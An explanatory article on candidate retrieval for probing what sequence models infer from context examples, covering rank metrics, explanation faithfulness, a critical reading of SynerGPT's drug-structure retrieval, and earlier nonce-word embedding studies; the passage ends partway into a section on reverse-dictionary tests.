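# Retrieving candidate outputs to see what a model has inferred from its context

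## Context, prediction and explanation

Candidate retrieval is a method for examining what a sequence model has inferred from examples in its input. A researcher gives the model some solved cases, takes its prediction for an unsolved one, and finds which items in a fixed list are closest to that prediction. Repeating this with one more example each time shows how the closest item changes. *SynerGPT* (Edwards, Khot and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a model that predicts which cancer drugs work better together. The paper presents retrieval as a way to understand the model's "thought process", but concedes that it does not fully address explainability.

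### A model that learns from its input

A sequence model reads an ordered input and predicts an output at each position. A language model, the most familiar kind, reads text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training and normally fixed afterwards.

Suppose someone gives a language model this input:

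Egypt → Cairo
Japan → Tokyo
Canada → Ottawa
Turkey → ?

Suppose a model's input pairs Egypt with Cairo, Japan with Tokyo and Canada with Ottawa, then ends with Turkey. A good model continues with Ankara, although the input contains no instructions. The first two pairs fit at least two rules, "name the capital" and "name the largest city", because Cairo and Tokyo are both. The third pair rules out "name the largest city", because Ottawa is Canada's capital but Toronto is larger. The choice of rule matters for Turkey, whose largest city is Istanbul.

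Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They used the term in-context learning for this ability to adapt to a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. They typically supplied 10 to 100 solved cases, called context examples, which was as many as GPT-3's input could hold. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a case much like the one above. After the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish" for Marie Curie.

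"Learning" is used loosely here, since Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its context or recognises one from its training. When the task is naming capitals, the model is surely recognising it, at least in part, because any large body of text pairs countries with their capitals. The drug model's task is harder. A placeholder stands for a drug absent from its training data, so anything specific to that drug has to come from the context.

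Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, would apply the term "in-context learning" much more widely, to any case where earlier context makes later predictions non-trivially better. That includes much ordinary language use. Candidate retrieval needs only the narrower sense, in which solved cases are followed by a question, because a researcher can then add evidence in countable units.

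Most current sequence models are transformers, networks that process their input through a stack of layers. At each layer, a transformer holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each position. These vectors, which lie between the input and the output, are called hidden states. The next layer computes a new vector for each position from the old one and the vectors at other positions. The drug model has 12 layers and vectors of 256 numbers. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, so it computes nearly 200,000 hidden states for a full input of 2,048 tokens. Since the weights don't change during this process, whatever the model takes from the three pairs of countries and cities has to reach the answer through these vectors, but nobody can tell what it is by looking at the raw numbers.

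In GPT-type models, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The prediction after the second example therefore cannot depend on the third, even when all three are in the same input, so it makes sense to speak of the model's prediction "after two examples".

### From a prediction to a ranked list

Comparing a prediction with a list of items requires both to be in the same form. An embedding is a vector that represents an item, such as a word or a molecule, so that similar items lie close together. The candidate pool is the fixed set of items the researcher considers, each with its embedding. If the model is trained to predict the embedding of the right item, the researcher can measure how close each candidate's embedding is to the prediction.

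The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors A and B:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖A‖ is the length of A. The result ranges from −1, when the vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction, and is 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors' lengths do not affect the result.

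Suppose the pool contains five cities, each with an invented embedding of two coordinates. Real embeddings often have hundreds. Suppose also that the model's output for Turkey is the vector (5, 12) after two examples and (12, 5) after three. Both vectors have length 13, and every candidate has length 1. Ankara's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), so its dot product with the output after three examples is 12 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 12.6, and the cosine is 12.6 / 13, or about 0.97.

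| Candidate | Embedding | Cosine after two examples | Rank | Cosine after three examples | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankara | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.86 | 3 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Istanbul | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.97 | 1 | 0.86 | 3 |
| Izmir | (0, 1) | 0.92 | 2 | 0.38 | 4 |
| Rabat | (1, 0) | 0.38 | 5 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Casablanca | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.51 | 4 | −0.25 | 5 |

Ankara moves from third place to first, and Rabat, the capital of a different country, moves from last to second. A wrong answer near the top can hint at the kind of thing the model is now predicting, which is a large part of the reason to read a ranked list instead of just the best answer.

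Everything here depends on the embeddings, and cosine similarity does not suit all of them. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary even where the dot products (the A · B above) are well defined. For example, if a film recommender were trained using only the dot products between user vectors and film vectors, doubling the first coordinate of every film and halving the first coordinate of every user would change the cosines between films but leave every user's score for each film the same. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) states that cosine similarity can measure meaning only if the training of the embedding model took it into account.

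### Measures of rank

A single ranked list is weak evidence, so researchers run many test cases and summarise the rank of the correct item across them. Suppose the correct item ranks 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 on five questions with five candidates each. The last column below gives the value expected from random rankings.

| Measure | Definition | Value here | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | share of cases with the correct item at rank 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
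| Mean rank | sum of the ranks divided by the number of cases | 2.4 | 3 |
| Median rank | middle value when the ranks stand in order | 2 | 3 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | average of 1/rank | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Top-1 accuracy is easy to interpret but ignores near misses, since a correct item at rank 2 counts the same as one at rank 2,000. The mean rank reflects every change in rank, but in a large pool a few very bad cases can dominate it. The median is less sensitive to those cases. Mean reciprocal rank gives most weight to the top of the list, so a move from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5 to a case's score, while a move from 5 to 4 adds only 0.05. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, advised against relying on mean reciprocal rank. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based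 Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, were less critical and noted that the arguments against it are disputed.

These figures are hard to interpret without the size of the pool. A mean rank of 10 may be excellent among a million candidates, as Berrendorf and colleagues point out, but it is about what random scores would give among 20. With N candidates, the mean rank expected by chance is (N + 1)/2. Berrendorf and colleagues propose a rescaled version, 1 − (mean rank − 1)/(chance mean rank − 1), which equals 1 for perfect ranking and 0 for chance. In the example it is 1 − 1.4/2 = 0.3, a weaker result than "2.4 out of 5" might suggest. For mean reciprocal rank, Hoyt and colleagues give a chance value of ln N/(N − 1). This continuous approximation gives 0.40 for five candidates, where the exact average is 0.46, so with small pools it is better to average the reciprocals of the ranks directly.

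Evaluations also need a rule for ranking tied candidates. If a model gives every candidate the same score and the evaluation program places the correct item first, the program will report perfect performance even though the scores don't separate the correct item from the others. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend ranking the correct item at the average of the best and worst positions that the tie allows.

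### The procedure in four steps

With these pieces in place, candidate retrieval comes down to a short loop:

1. Supply the model with n context examples and the unsolved case.
2. Take the model's prediction for the unsolved case, as a vector in the same space as the candidates' embeddings.
3. Rank the candidate pool by cosine similarity to that vector. Note the top items and, if there is a known right answer, its rank.
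4. Add one example and repeat with n + 1.

The model's prediction at n = 0, when it has no evidence about the particular case, serves as a baseline. Plotting the rank of the correct item against n gives a growth curve. Brown and colleagues had already plotted similar curves for accuracy. When GPT-3 had to remove random symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and more steeply for larger models. Candidate retrieval also shows which item the model's prediction most resembles at each point, even when that item is wrong.

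The loop assumes that the model can make sensible use of a short context. Edwards and colleagues trained their model to do this by averaging the error over every prefix of the example list, so that it learned to predict after no examples, after one, after two and so on. A model trained only on full lists might do badly after two examples because its training included no short lists. Its growth curve would then reflect both this gap in training and the lack of evidence.

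### Three questions about one answer

Suppose the model's answer has changed from Istanbul to Ankara. One can ask what the model has inferred, which examples led to that inference, and how it computed the answer from the examples. These questions are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence.

"The model has inferred the capital rule" is shorthand for "the examples have shifted the model's predictions toward answers that fit the rule." A ranked list shows the predicted answers directly, but the reader has to guess the rule behind them. Cairo, Tokyo, Ottawa and Ankara, for example, are all both capitals and seats of government. Only a question where those two descriptions give different answers could show which one the model's predictions follow. The Netherlands would work, because its capital is Amsterdam but its government sits in The Hague.

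It is harder to tell which examples were responsible, because how much each one seems to contribute depends on their order. In the run above, the answer changed when the Canada pair was added. If Canada had come first, the model might have settled on capitals at once, and the Egypt and Japan pairs would have appeared to add nothing. In the original order, those two pairs would have looked useful because they established that the answer was a prominent city. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that heat-map explanations, which score the importance of each part of the input, assume that the parts contribute independently. Context examples that together narrow down a shared rule violate this assumption.

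Ranked lists of outputs do not show how a model computed them. One model might form an internal representation of "capital of" and apply it to Turkey, while another might keep a running score for several rules and blend their answers. Both could produce exactly the table of cosines above. Two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods, and there is no obvious reason why neural networks should differ in this respect. Jacovi and Goldberg find that some tests of explanations nevertheless assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which would mean that enough ranked lists could settle how a model works. Evidence about the computation instead has to come from inside the model, for instance from changing a hidden state and observing whether the output changes as predicted.

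### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have one without the other, and they illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system decided. The example is artificial, but it shows why better performance by users cannot count as evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst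 case, for example when a judge relies on one to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

The two may still tend to go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used both standards to score explanations that language models wrote for their own answers, and found a positive correlation on two datasets. The evidence is thin because the sample was small, as the paper cautions, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility rather than a person.

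Correctness is separate from both standards. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Camburu warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the right answer. The warning applies to candidate retrieval because every rank measure above scores the prediction against the right answer. A growth curve that reaches rank 1 shows that the model got the answer right. An explanation of a wrong prediction can be just as faithful, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness tests not to use any human-provided right answers.

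They also doubt that any explanation of a large network will be perfectly faithful, since explanations lose information by simplifying. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For candidate retrieval, the answer depends heavily on what someone claims the list shows. By construction, the list contains the items nearest to the model's prediction. It gives very little support to claims about the computation, such as that the model considered Istanbul and then rejected it.

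## Retrieving drug structures as synergy examples accumulate

Edwards and colleagues built SynerGPT to predict whether two cancer drugs work better in combination. They then trained a second version that predicts a drug's chemical structure from the results of combining it with other drugs, and matched its predictions against the structures of real drugs. The molecules they present as a view of the model's "thought process" come from this second version.

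### Synergy records and the placeholder

Two drugs are synergistic if their combined effect is greater than expected from their separate effects. Laboratories usually test for synergy on cell lines, which are populations of cells grown from a single source such as a lung tumour, but they can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The dataset behind SynerGPT, a version of the public database DrugCombDB, has 2,956 drugs and 112 cell lines, which allow about 489 million combinations of two drugs and a cell line. Its 191,391 results cover at most 0.04 percent of them.

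Each result is a tuple of four entries: the first drug, the second drug, the cell line and a label. The tuple (vismodegib, mithramycin A, NCI-H226, True) means that vismodegib and mithramycin A are synergistic in the lung cancer line NCI-H226. Each context example for SynerGPT is one such tuple, and the question at the end of the input is a tuple without its label.

SynerGPT receives no names, structures or other facts about the drugs. Each drug starts as a vector of random numbers, and training adjusts that vector until it helps to predict the labels. SynerGPT can therefore learn only how a drug behaves in combination. Lacking the other information may not be much of a handicap. In a separate experiment, Edwards and colleagues replaced the names of drugs and cell lines with arbitrary words, such as "rabbit" and "fish" for two drugs and "book" for a cell line, and language models did about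 as well as they had with the real names.

A drug absent from the training data has no adjusted vector, so SynerGPT represents it with a placeholder, UNKNOWN. To teach the model to use the placeholder, the researchers replaced one of the two drugs in each training question, chosen at random, with UNKNOWN throughout the input. UNKNOWN stands for different drugs in different inputs, so its starting vector cannot identify any of them, and the model has to infer what it can from the surrounding tuples. For testing, the researchers held out 50 drugs by removing every tuple that contained any of them from the training data. A second placeholder covers tuples in which both drugs are unknown.

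Unknown-First, the most successful strategy for choosing context examples when a drug is unknown, first picks tuples that contain that drug. If there are too few, it adds tuples that share the other drug or the cell line with the question, then random ones. It puts the less relevant tuples earlier in the input.

### How much the examples help with synergy

Without any examples, SynerGPT gave the vismodegib combination described above a score of 0.46, just below the 0.5 needed to classify it correctly. With 20 examples that contained vismodegib, the score rose to 0.79. Edwards and colleagues measured the effect over the whole test set with ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen synergistic combination above a randomly chosen non-synergistic one (50 percent for guessing).

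| Model | Without examples of the unknown drugs | With 20 per drug | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSynergy | 67.5 | 71.6 | 4.1 |
| DeepDDS | 72.1 | 75.5 | 3.4 |
| SciBERT with arbitrary words | 67.7 | 73.8 | 6.1 |
| SynerGPT, Unknown-First | 74.0 | 77.7 | 3.7 |

DeepSynergy and DeepDDS are earlier models that use chemical features of the drugs, and SciBERT is a language model trained on scientific text. SynerGPT scores best in both columns without any change to its weights, while the other three models train on the extra examples.

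The paper also claims that SynerGPT uses the examples more effectively than DeepDDS, but this claim has little support. The text reports a gain of 1.3 points for DeepDDS, but the scores in the paper's table differ by 3.4, which is close to SynerGPT's gain of 3.7. SciBERT gains more than either, though it starts from a lower score.

The first column matters more for retrieval. SynerGPT reaches 74.0 without any information about the unknown drug, so most of its success comes from the other drug and the cell line. The examples add a real but fairly small improvement, and any inference about the drug's identity has to come from them.

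Ten Unknown-First examples lowered the score from 82.9 to 81.7 when the unknown item was a cell line instead of a drug. The researchers attribute this drop to the small number of cell lines, since a model that trains on only about 90 has few chances to learn how cell lines differ in general. A different way of choosing the training examples produced a slight gain, from 83.5 to 83.8. The retrieval experiment covers only unknown drugs.

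### From the placeholder to a molecule

The retrieval version needs a target vector for each drug. Edwards and colleagues took these from MegaMolBART, an NVIDIA model trained on 1.45 billion molecules written as SMILES strings. SMILES is a notation that spells out a molecule's atoms and bonds as text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. MegaMolBART turns each string into a vector of 512 numbers, and these vectors are the embeddings of the candidate pool.

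A linear head, a matrix trained with the rest of the model, converts the 256-number final hidden state at the UNKNOWN position into a 512-number prediction. At this position, the model can use the labels of earlier tuples but not the label of the current tuple, which comes later. The prediction "after 12 examples" is therefore the one at the UNKNOWN position in the thirteenth tuple.

Training uses the average over prefixes that the previous section described:

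L(θ) = E[ (1/(n + 1)) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(M(Pⁱ), f(xᵢ₊₁)) ], with i running from 0 to n

Here θ stands for the model's weights, Pⁱ is the input with i solved tuples followed by the next question, M(Pⁱ) is the model's prediction, and f(xᵢ₊₁) is the right answer, which is a label for the synergy classifier and the hidden drug's MegaMolBART vector for the retrieval model. The function ℓ measures the error of one prediction, and wᵢ sets how much that error counts.

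The researchers chose a contrastive loss for ℓ, which compares each prediction with the right molecule and with the other molecules in the same training batch. Suppose a batch has b drugs. Let gᵢ be the true vector of drug i and pᵢ the model's prediction for it, both scaled to length 1 so that their dot product is their cosine similarity. With sᵢⱼ = e^τ (gᵢ · pⱼ), and averaging over the batch, the loss is

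ℓ = −(1/b) Σᵢ log[ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ] − (1/b) Σᵢ log[ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ]

The second term compares the prediction for drug i with every true molecule in the batch and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The loss from this term is small when the right molecule's share is close to 1. The first term does the same in reverse, comparing a true molecule with all the predictions.

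The number τ is also adjustable in training and controls how sharply the loss separates the candidates. Suppose a prediction has a cosine of 0.9 with the right molecule and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others. The right molecule gets a share of 51 percent if e^τ is 1 and 99.9 percent if e^τ is 10.

A low contrastive loss requires a prediction to be closer to the right molecule than to the others in the batch, but the prediction need not be very close to any of them. The nearest candidate may therefore still be a poor match.

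After training, the researchers rank the drugs in the pool by cosine similarity, as described earlier. They also tried a plain cosine loss and a version with five vectors for each drug, from five ways of writing its SMILES string. Weighting the errors by wᵢ = i/k, where k is apparently the total number of context examples, worked best.

### The average results against chance

For drugs seen in training, the mean rank of the correct molecule, averaged over five training runs, fell from about 1,500 to about 400 as the number of examples grew. Ranking 2,956 candidates at random gives a mean rank of 1,478.5, so performance began at about chance. This match is also good evidence that the candidate pool here was the whole dataset.

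A mean rank of 400 is within the top 14 percent of the pool. On the rescaled measure of Berrendorf and colleagues, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it comes to 0.73. This is clear evidence that the predictions depend on the examples, but it doesn't show how well the model does in a typical case. The mean would be about 400 if the model ranked the right drug first in 73 percent of cases and guessed in the rest, or if it ranked the right drug 400th every time. A median or a top-1 accuracy would distinguish these possibilities, but Edwards and colleagues report retrieval performance only as a mean rank.

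The model's success with these drugs may also rely heavily on memory. The researchers put every tuple without a held-out drug into the training set, so the context for a training drug must consist almost entirely of tuples the model had already trained on, with that drug hidden in some of them. During training, the model also received the drug's MegaMolBART vector as the right answer. It could do well by memorising each drug's combination results and recognising which drug they belong to. This still uses the context, but it is more like looking up a drug than inferring its chemistry.

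The 50 held-out drugs are the harder test because the model never trained with their vectors as targets. To produce a vector close to one of theirs, it must use a general relation between how drugs combine and their structures. Edwards and colleagues describe the results as better than random but considerably weaker than for the training drugs, and in their conclusions they call performance on unknown drugs low.

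They suspect that the examples may not contain enough information. A rough calculation supports this. Identifying one drug among 2,956 takes about 11.5 bits, the equivalent of 11 or 12 ideal yes-or-no answers. Twenty labels could supply that much only if each were nearly impossible to predict beforehand and the laboratory results had no noise. But the classifier already predicts many labels without knowing the drug, so an average label must carry much less than one bit about it.

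The drug names in the tuples can also provide clues, apart from the labels. If laboratories tested a certain drug only alongside a particular panel of other drugs, the names would narrow down the candidates even without the labels. The retrieval model could then improve with more examples without learning anything from synergy. Repeating the retrieval with the labels reversed would show how much they matter, but the paper includes no such control.

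The held-out drugs are unusually well studied, which raises a further doubt about how far the results extend. On average, the researchers' split puts 145,766 tuples in the training set and 45,624 in the three sets that involve held-out drugs. The 50 held-out drugs, under 2 percent of the total, therefore appear in about 24 percent of all tuples. That is an average of at least 900 tuples each, compared with about 100 for a training drug. A newly discovered compound with only a handful of results might be much harder to place.

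### Two drugs in detail

The paper's main illustration is adavosertib, an experimental cancer drug and one of the 50 held out. Edwards and colleagues show five of its context tuples, including one where it was synergistic with dactolisib in the ovarian cancer line OV90 and one where it was not synergistic with 5-fluorouracil in the line MSTO. They also show the top candidate after one, two, five, seven and twelve examples, omitting repeats. According to their caption, the retrieved structures get closer to adavosertib until the model retrieves adavosertib itself after twelve examples.

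How impressive this is depends on the pool. The caption refers to "the pool of held-out drugs", which suggests 50 candidates instead of 2,956. The probability that guesses at random would include the target at some point depends on how often the guess changes:

| Guesses over twelve steps | Chance of including the target, 50 candidates |
|---|---|
| The same drug every time | 2% |
| Five different drugs | 10% |
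| Twelve independent picks, repeats allowed | 22% |
| Twelve different drugs | 24% |

The drawings show five different molecules, so 10 percent is probably the fairest comparison. With the full pool of 2,956, twelve different guesses would include the target only 0.4 percent of the time, so a single success would be much stronger evidence.

At 10 percent per drug, about five of the 50 held-out drugs would produce a hit like this by chance, though the figure would still be fairly low if adavosertib were the only drug examined. The paper gives no rule for choosing the example, and it reports retrieving the right drug or a similar one "in multiple cases", without a count. If it had stated how many of the 50 drugs ranked first after 20 examples, readers could compare that number with the one drug expected by chance.

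The gradual approach to the target might be stronger evidence than retrieving the target itself. But any sequence that ends at the target gets closer in its last step, so the evidence for a gradual approach has to come from the four molecules before it. The figure shows these as drawings without similarity scores, so a reader who is not a chemist has to rely on the caption for the trend.

The second illustration is a training drug, 2-amino-6-methoxypurine arabinoside, better known as the leukaemia drug nelarabine. The model never ranked it first, even after 20 examples. Instead, it retrieved two drugs with almost the same structure. Edwards and colleagues suggest these might act on the same target in the body, but they did not test this in a laboratory.

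Top-1 accuracy does not capture near misses like this one. But nelarabine was in the training data, so this case is not evidence that the model places unfamiliar molecules correctly.

### How the examples were chosen and weighted

Edwards and colleagues selected adavosertib's twelve examples with a genetic algorithm rather than at random. This search method keeps a population of possible solutions, recombines the better ones and makes random changes. They wanted to know which examples help the synergy classifier most because they aimed to design a standard panel of tests that a laboratory could run on a patient's tumour.

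The researchers divided the tuples with held-out drugs into three equal sets of about 15,208: a bank of possible examples, a validation set and a test set. Each candidate solution assigned 20 tuples from the bank to each of the 50 drugs, 1,000 in total. Every tuple had to contain the drug it was assigned to, and no tuple could appear twice. The algorithm started with eight solutions and scored each by the classifier's ROC-AUC on the validation set. It then repeatedly took four of them as parents, joined the first part of one to the second part of another and changed 10 percent of the entries at random, always keeping the best solutions so far. The search took 351 evaluations, and the classifier's weights stayed fixed.

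On the test set, the selected examples gave a ROC-AUC of 81.5, compared with an average of 79.2 for ordinary Unknown-First contexts. Drawing 351 contexts at random and keeping the best gave 80.8, so much of the gain came from trying many contexts. Picking the examples that looked best individually did worse than random choice, which suggests that the examples work in combination.

The result "after 12 examples" relied on much more data than those 12 examples. The algorithm selected from a bank of about 300 tuples for each drug, guided by the labels of about 300 more in the validation set, so a laboratory with only twelve results for a new drug could not have made the same selection. The algorithm also scored complete sets of 20, so it did not favour a sensible order or a useful first twelve. It selected for better synergy predictions, and the examples that produce these may not be the ones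 that reveal most about a drug's structure. The paper does not compare retrieval from the selected contexts with retrieval from ordinary ones, so it is hard to say how much the selection contributed to the adavosertib result.

The training weights affect the other end of the growth curve. Under wᵢ = i/k, the prediction without examples has zero weight, so training never corrects it directly. If k is 20, the predictions after one to five examples together receive 7 percent of the total weight, while those after 16 to 20 receive 43 percent. Equal weights would give each group 24 percent.

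This weighting makes sense for getting the best retrieval from a full context. It is less suitable for studying how an inference develops, because the early predictions may be poor partly for lack of training. They still benefit from what the model learns at later positions, since all positions share the same parameters, and it is uncertain how much the lack of training affects them. But the fall from 1,500 to 400 comes from the weighted version, so the accumulating evidence may not account for all of it.

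### Two models under one name

The most serious problem for the explanatory claim is that different models predict synergy and retrieve molecules. Edwards and colleagues trained the retrieval model from scratch. It shares the classifier's architecture and data split, but has its own weights and a different loss, and it makes its prediction at the placeholder instead of at the cell line.

The two models also learn from different information. The classifier never receives a chemical structure, and its training doesn't require it to represent one. It might reduce adavosertib to a few tendencies, such as "usually synergistic with drugs that damage DNA", and predict labels well from those. The retrieval model is trained to output a structure. If it outputs adavosertib, that shows a network of this kind can infer the molecule from the examples, but not that the classifier made the same inference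 or that its synergy predictions depend on one like it.

The paper describes the retrieved molecules as a visualisation of SynerGPT's understanding of the unknown drug, and offers them as support for explaining the synergy model. This is partly defensible, because two networks with the same architecture and the same contexts may well pick up many of the same regularities, and a drug's structure does influence how it combines with others. The objection would not apply if the paper claimed only to show what the retrieval model predicts, since the ranked list is that model's output.

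A fairly simple test of the connection would be to replace UNKNOWN in the classifier's input with a drug that the retrieval model ranks first for a given context, provided the classifier was trained on that drug. If the classifier treats the unknown drug as similar to the top-ranked one, its synergy predictions should change little, and they should change more when the replacement is a low-ranked drug. This result would give some reason to read the retrieved molecules as information about the classifier, though it would not show how the classifier computes its answers. The paper does not report such a test.

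Edwards and colleagues concede that "retrieval doesn't fully address explainability", describe their approach as "very much a black box", and call for research on the model's mechanisms. They add that medicine often uses drugs whose workings pharmacologists cannot fully explain, such as metformin and general anaesthetics. This is a reasonable argument for using a model that predicts well, but it has no bearing on whether the retrieved molecules explain the model.

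### Later work by the same author

The lead author later treated the task mainly as a route to new drugs. His doctoral dissertation, *Integrating natural language with molecular structure* (Edwards, 2025), groups it with generating molecules from text and describing molecules in words. The abstract presents all three as tools for discovery and does not mention explaining a model. In *mCLM*, Edwards, Han and colleagues (2025) turned to a language model that generates molecules chemists can make.

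The SynerGPT paper anticipated a move from retrieval to generation and described it as easy, because a generative model could turn the predicted vector into a new molecule without any change to SynerGPT's architecture. This would help drug design, since retrieval can only return drugs that are already in the pool. However, it would make it harder to examine what the model has inferred. Without a fixed pool there is no rank and no simple chance level, so a researcher would need another standard for deciding whether a generated molecule is close to the right one. The generative model's own biases would also affect the result, so a plausible-looking molecule might owe more to the generator than to the synergy examples.

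## Ranking known words to test what was learned about an unknown one

Researchers ranked known words around an unknown one several years before SynerGPT did the same with drugs. In the early experiments, a program computed a vector for a new word from a sentence or two, and the researcher checked which known words had nearby vectors. Later experiments gave a language model a description and had it produce the word. They also included a deliberately false example to test whether the model was copying from its context, a control that the drug experiment lacked.

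### A vector from one definition

Word2Vec, a widely used program for making word embeddings, trains each word's vector to predict the words that appear near it. It normally needs many occurrences of a word to learn its vector. Herbelot and Baroni (2017), in *High-risk learning*, adapted it to learn from a single sentence and called the result Nonce2Vec, because linguists call a word invented for one occasion a nonce word.

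Their 300 test words already had good vectors, trained on 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia. For each test word, they kept the existing vector as the right answer and gave Nonce2Vec only the first sentence of the word's Wikipedia article. For insulin, this sentence describes a peptide hormone produced by beta cells in the pancreas. They then ranked all 259,376 vectors in the vocabulary by closeness to the new vector and recorded where the original vector ranked.

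Nonce2Vec starts the new word's vector as the sum of the vectors of the known words in its definition, then adjusts it by Word2Vec's usual training, with large steps at first. The step size after t training steps is e^(−t/70), so it begins at 1, 40 times Word2Vec's usual value, and falls to 0.37 after 70 steps. Only the new word's vector changes, so one sentence cannot distort the other words' vectors.

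*A La Carte Embedding* (Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues, 2018) replaced this training with a single matrix multiplication. The method corrects a weakness of plain sums: word vectors share a few common directions, and adding the vectors exaggerates them. Suppose two new words have the context sums (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first coordinate is large for almost every word. Their cosine is 0.98, although the second coordinate, which carries the meaning, has opposite signs. A matrix that divides the first coordinate by 10 turns the sums into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

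À la carte embedding learns such a correction from words whose vectors are already known. For each known word w, let v_w be its existing vector and u_w the average of its contexts, where each context is the sum of the vectors of the surrounding words. The method finds the matrix A that minimises

Σ_w ‖v_w − A u_w‖²

and then gives a new word the vector A u, where u comes from its own context. For the definition test, Khodak and colleagues fitted A without the 300 test words and used only words that occurred at least 1,000 times.

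| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Word2Vec training | 0.00007 | 111,012 |
| Sum of context words, without very common words | 0.03686 | 861 |
| Nonce2Vec | 0.04907 | 623 |
| À la carte | 0.07058 | 165.5 |

Ordinary Word2Vec learned almost nothing from one sentence, since random ranking would give a median rank of about 130,000 and a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.00005. À la carte's median rank is within the top 0.07 percent of the vocabulary, but the right word is still missing from the ten nearest words in more than half of the cases. À la carte's reciprocal ranks over 300 words add up to about 21.2, so it ranked the right vector first for at most 21 of them.

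A method can rank well without learning from the context. In *Bad Form*, Van Hautte, Emerson and Rei (2019) ignored the definitions and averaged the vectors of words with the same stem as the test word, such as "wanderers" for "wanderer", and got a median rank of 2. À la carte does not use spelling, and its median rank was 155 when they retrained the vocabulary without the related words, so its result seems to come from the definitions.

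The same problem affects curves that plot score against number of sentences. Khodak and colleagues also built a test with 1 to 128 sentences for each of 455 rare words, scored by how well the resulting similarities agreed with human ratings. In Van Hautte and colleagues' runs, à la carte's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.19 with one sentence to 0.40 with 32, then levelled off. A model that combined spelling with context scored 0.49 with no sentences and 0.47 with 64. Without the score at zero, a reader might credit the sentences for information that came from the spelling.

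### Words that have no right answer

The chimera test, created by Lazaridou, Marelli and Baroni, uses made-up concepts, each with an invented name and each a blend of two related things, such as a buffalo and an elephant. The researchers took sentences about either real thing and replaced its name with the invented one. People and programs then get two, four or six of these sentences.

No existing vector can serve as the target, so the test compares rankings instead. Herbelot and Baroni give the example of "valtuor", a blend of cucumber and celery. After reading two sentences, people rated its similarity to six known words:

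| Rhubarb | Onion | Strawberry | Cushion | Pear | Limousine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 1.29 |

A program ranks the same words by cosine similarity to its vector for "valtuor". Its score is Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. The score is 1 when the rankings agree and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A program that agreed with people except on the order of "cushion" and "pear" would score 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94. It would lose points for placing valtuor, a vegetable, closer to "pear" than to "cushion", which suggests that the human ratings are rather noisy.

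| Method | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, without very common words | 0.338 | 0.362 | 0.408 |
| Nonce2Vec | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.389 |
| À la carte | 0.363 | 0.384 | 0.394 |

All three improve with more sentences, but no method is clearly best, which Van Hautte and colleagues attribute to the small test set of 110 chimeras. When they used all 330, a plain sum that gave more weight to nearby words did best.

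The number of sentences is also a crude measure of evidence, because some sentences reveal more about a word than others. *An Attention-Based Model for Predicting Contextual Informativeness and Curriculum Learning Applications* (Nam, Jurgens and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with tesgüino, a drink made from maize. A sentence about brewers fermenting corn kernels to make it reveals far more than one that mentions a bottle of it on a table, and a sentence about a family who like it reveals less still. Herbelot and Baroni suspect that this variation hurt Nonce2Vec on the chimeras, because it takes its largest steps at the start, whether or not the first sentence is informative.

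### From a description to a word

It is easy to see how à la carte reaches its ranking, because the whole computation is a sum and a matrix multiplication. Large language models can do a similar task without any special procedure for new words, but their computation is much harder to follow. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested them with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model gets a description and must produce the word. The input contains solved cases such as "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon" and ends with a new description and an arrow.

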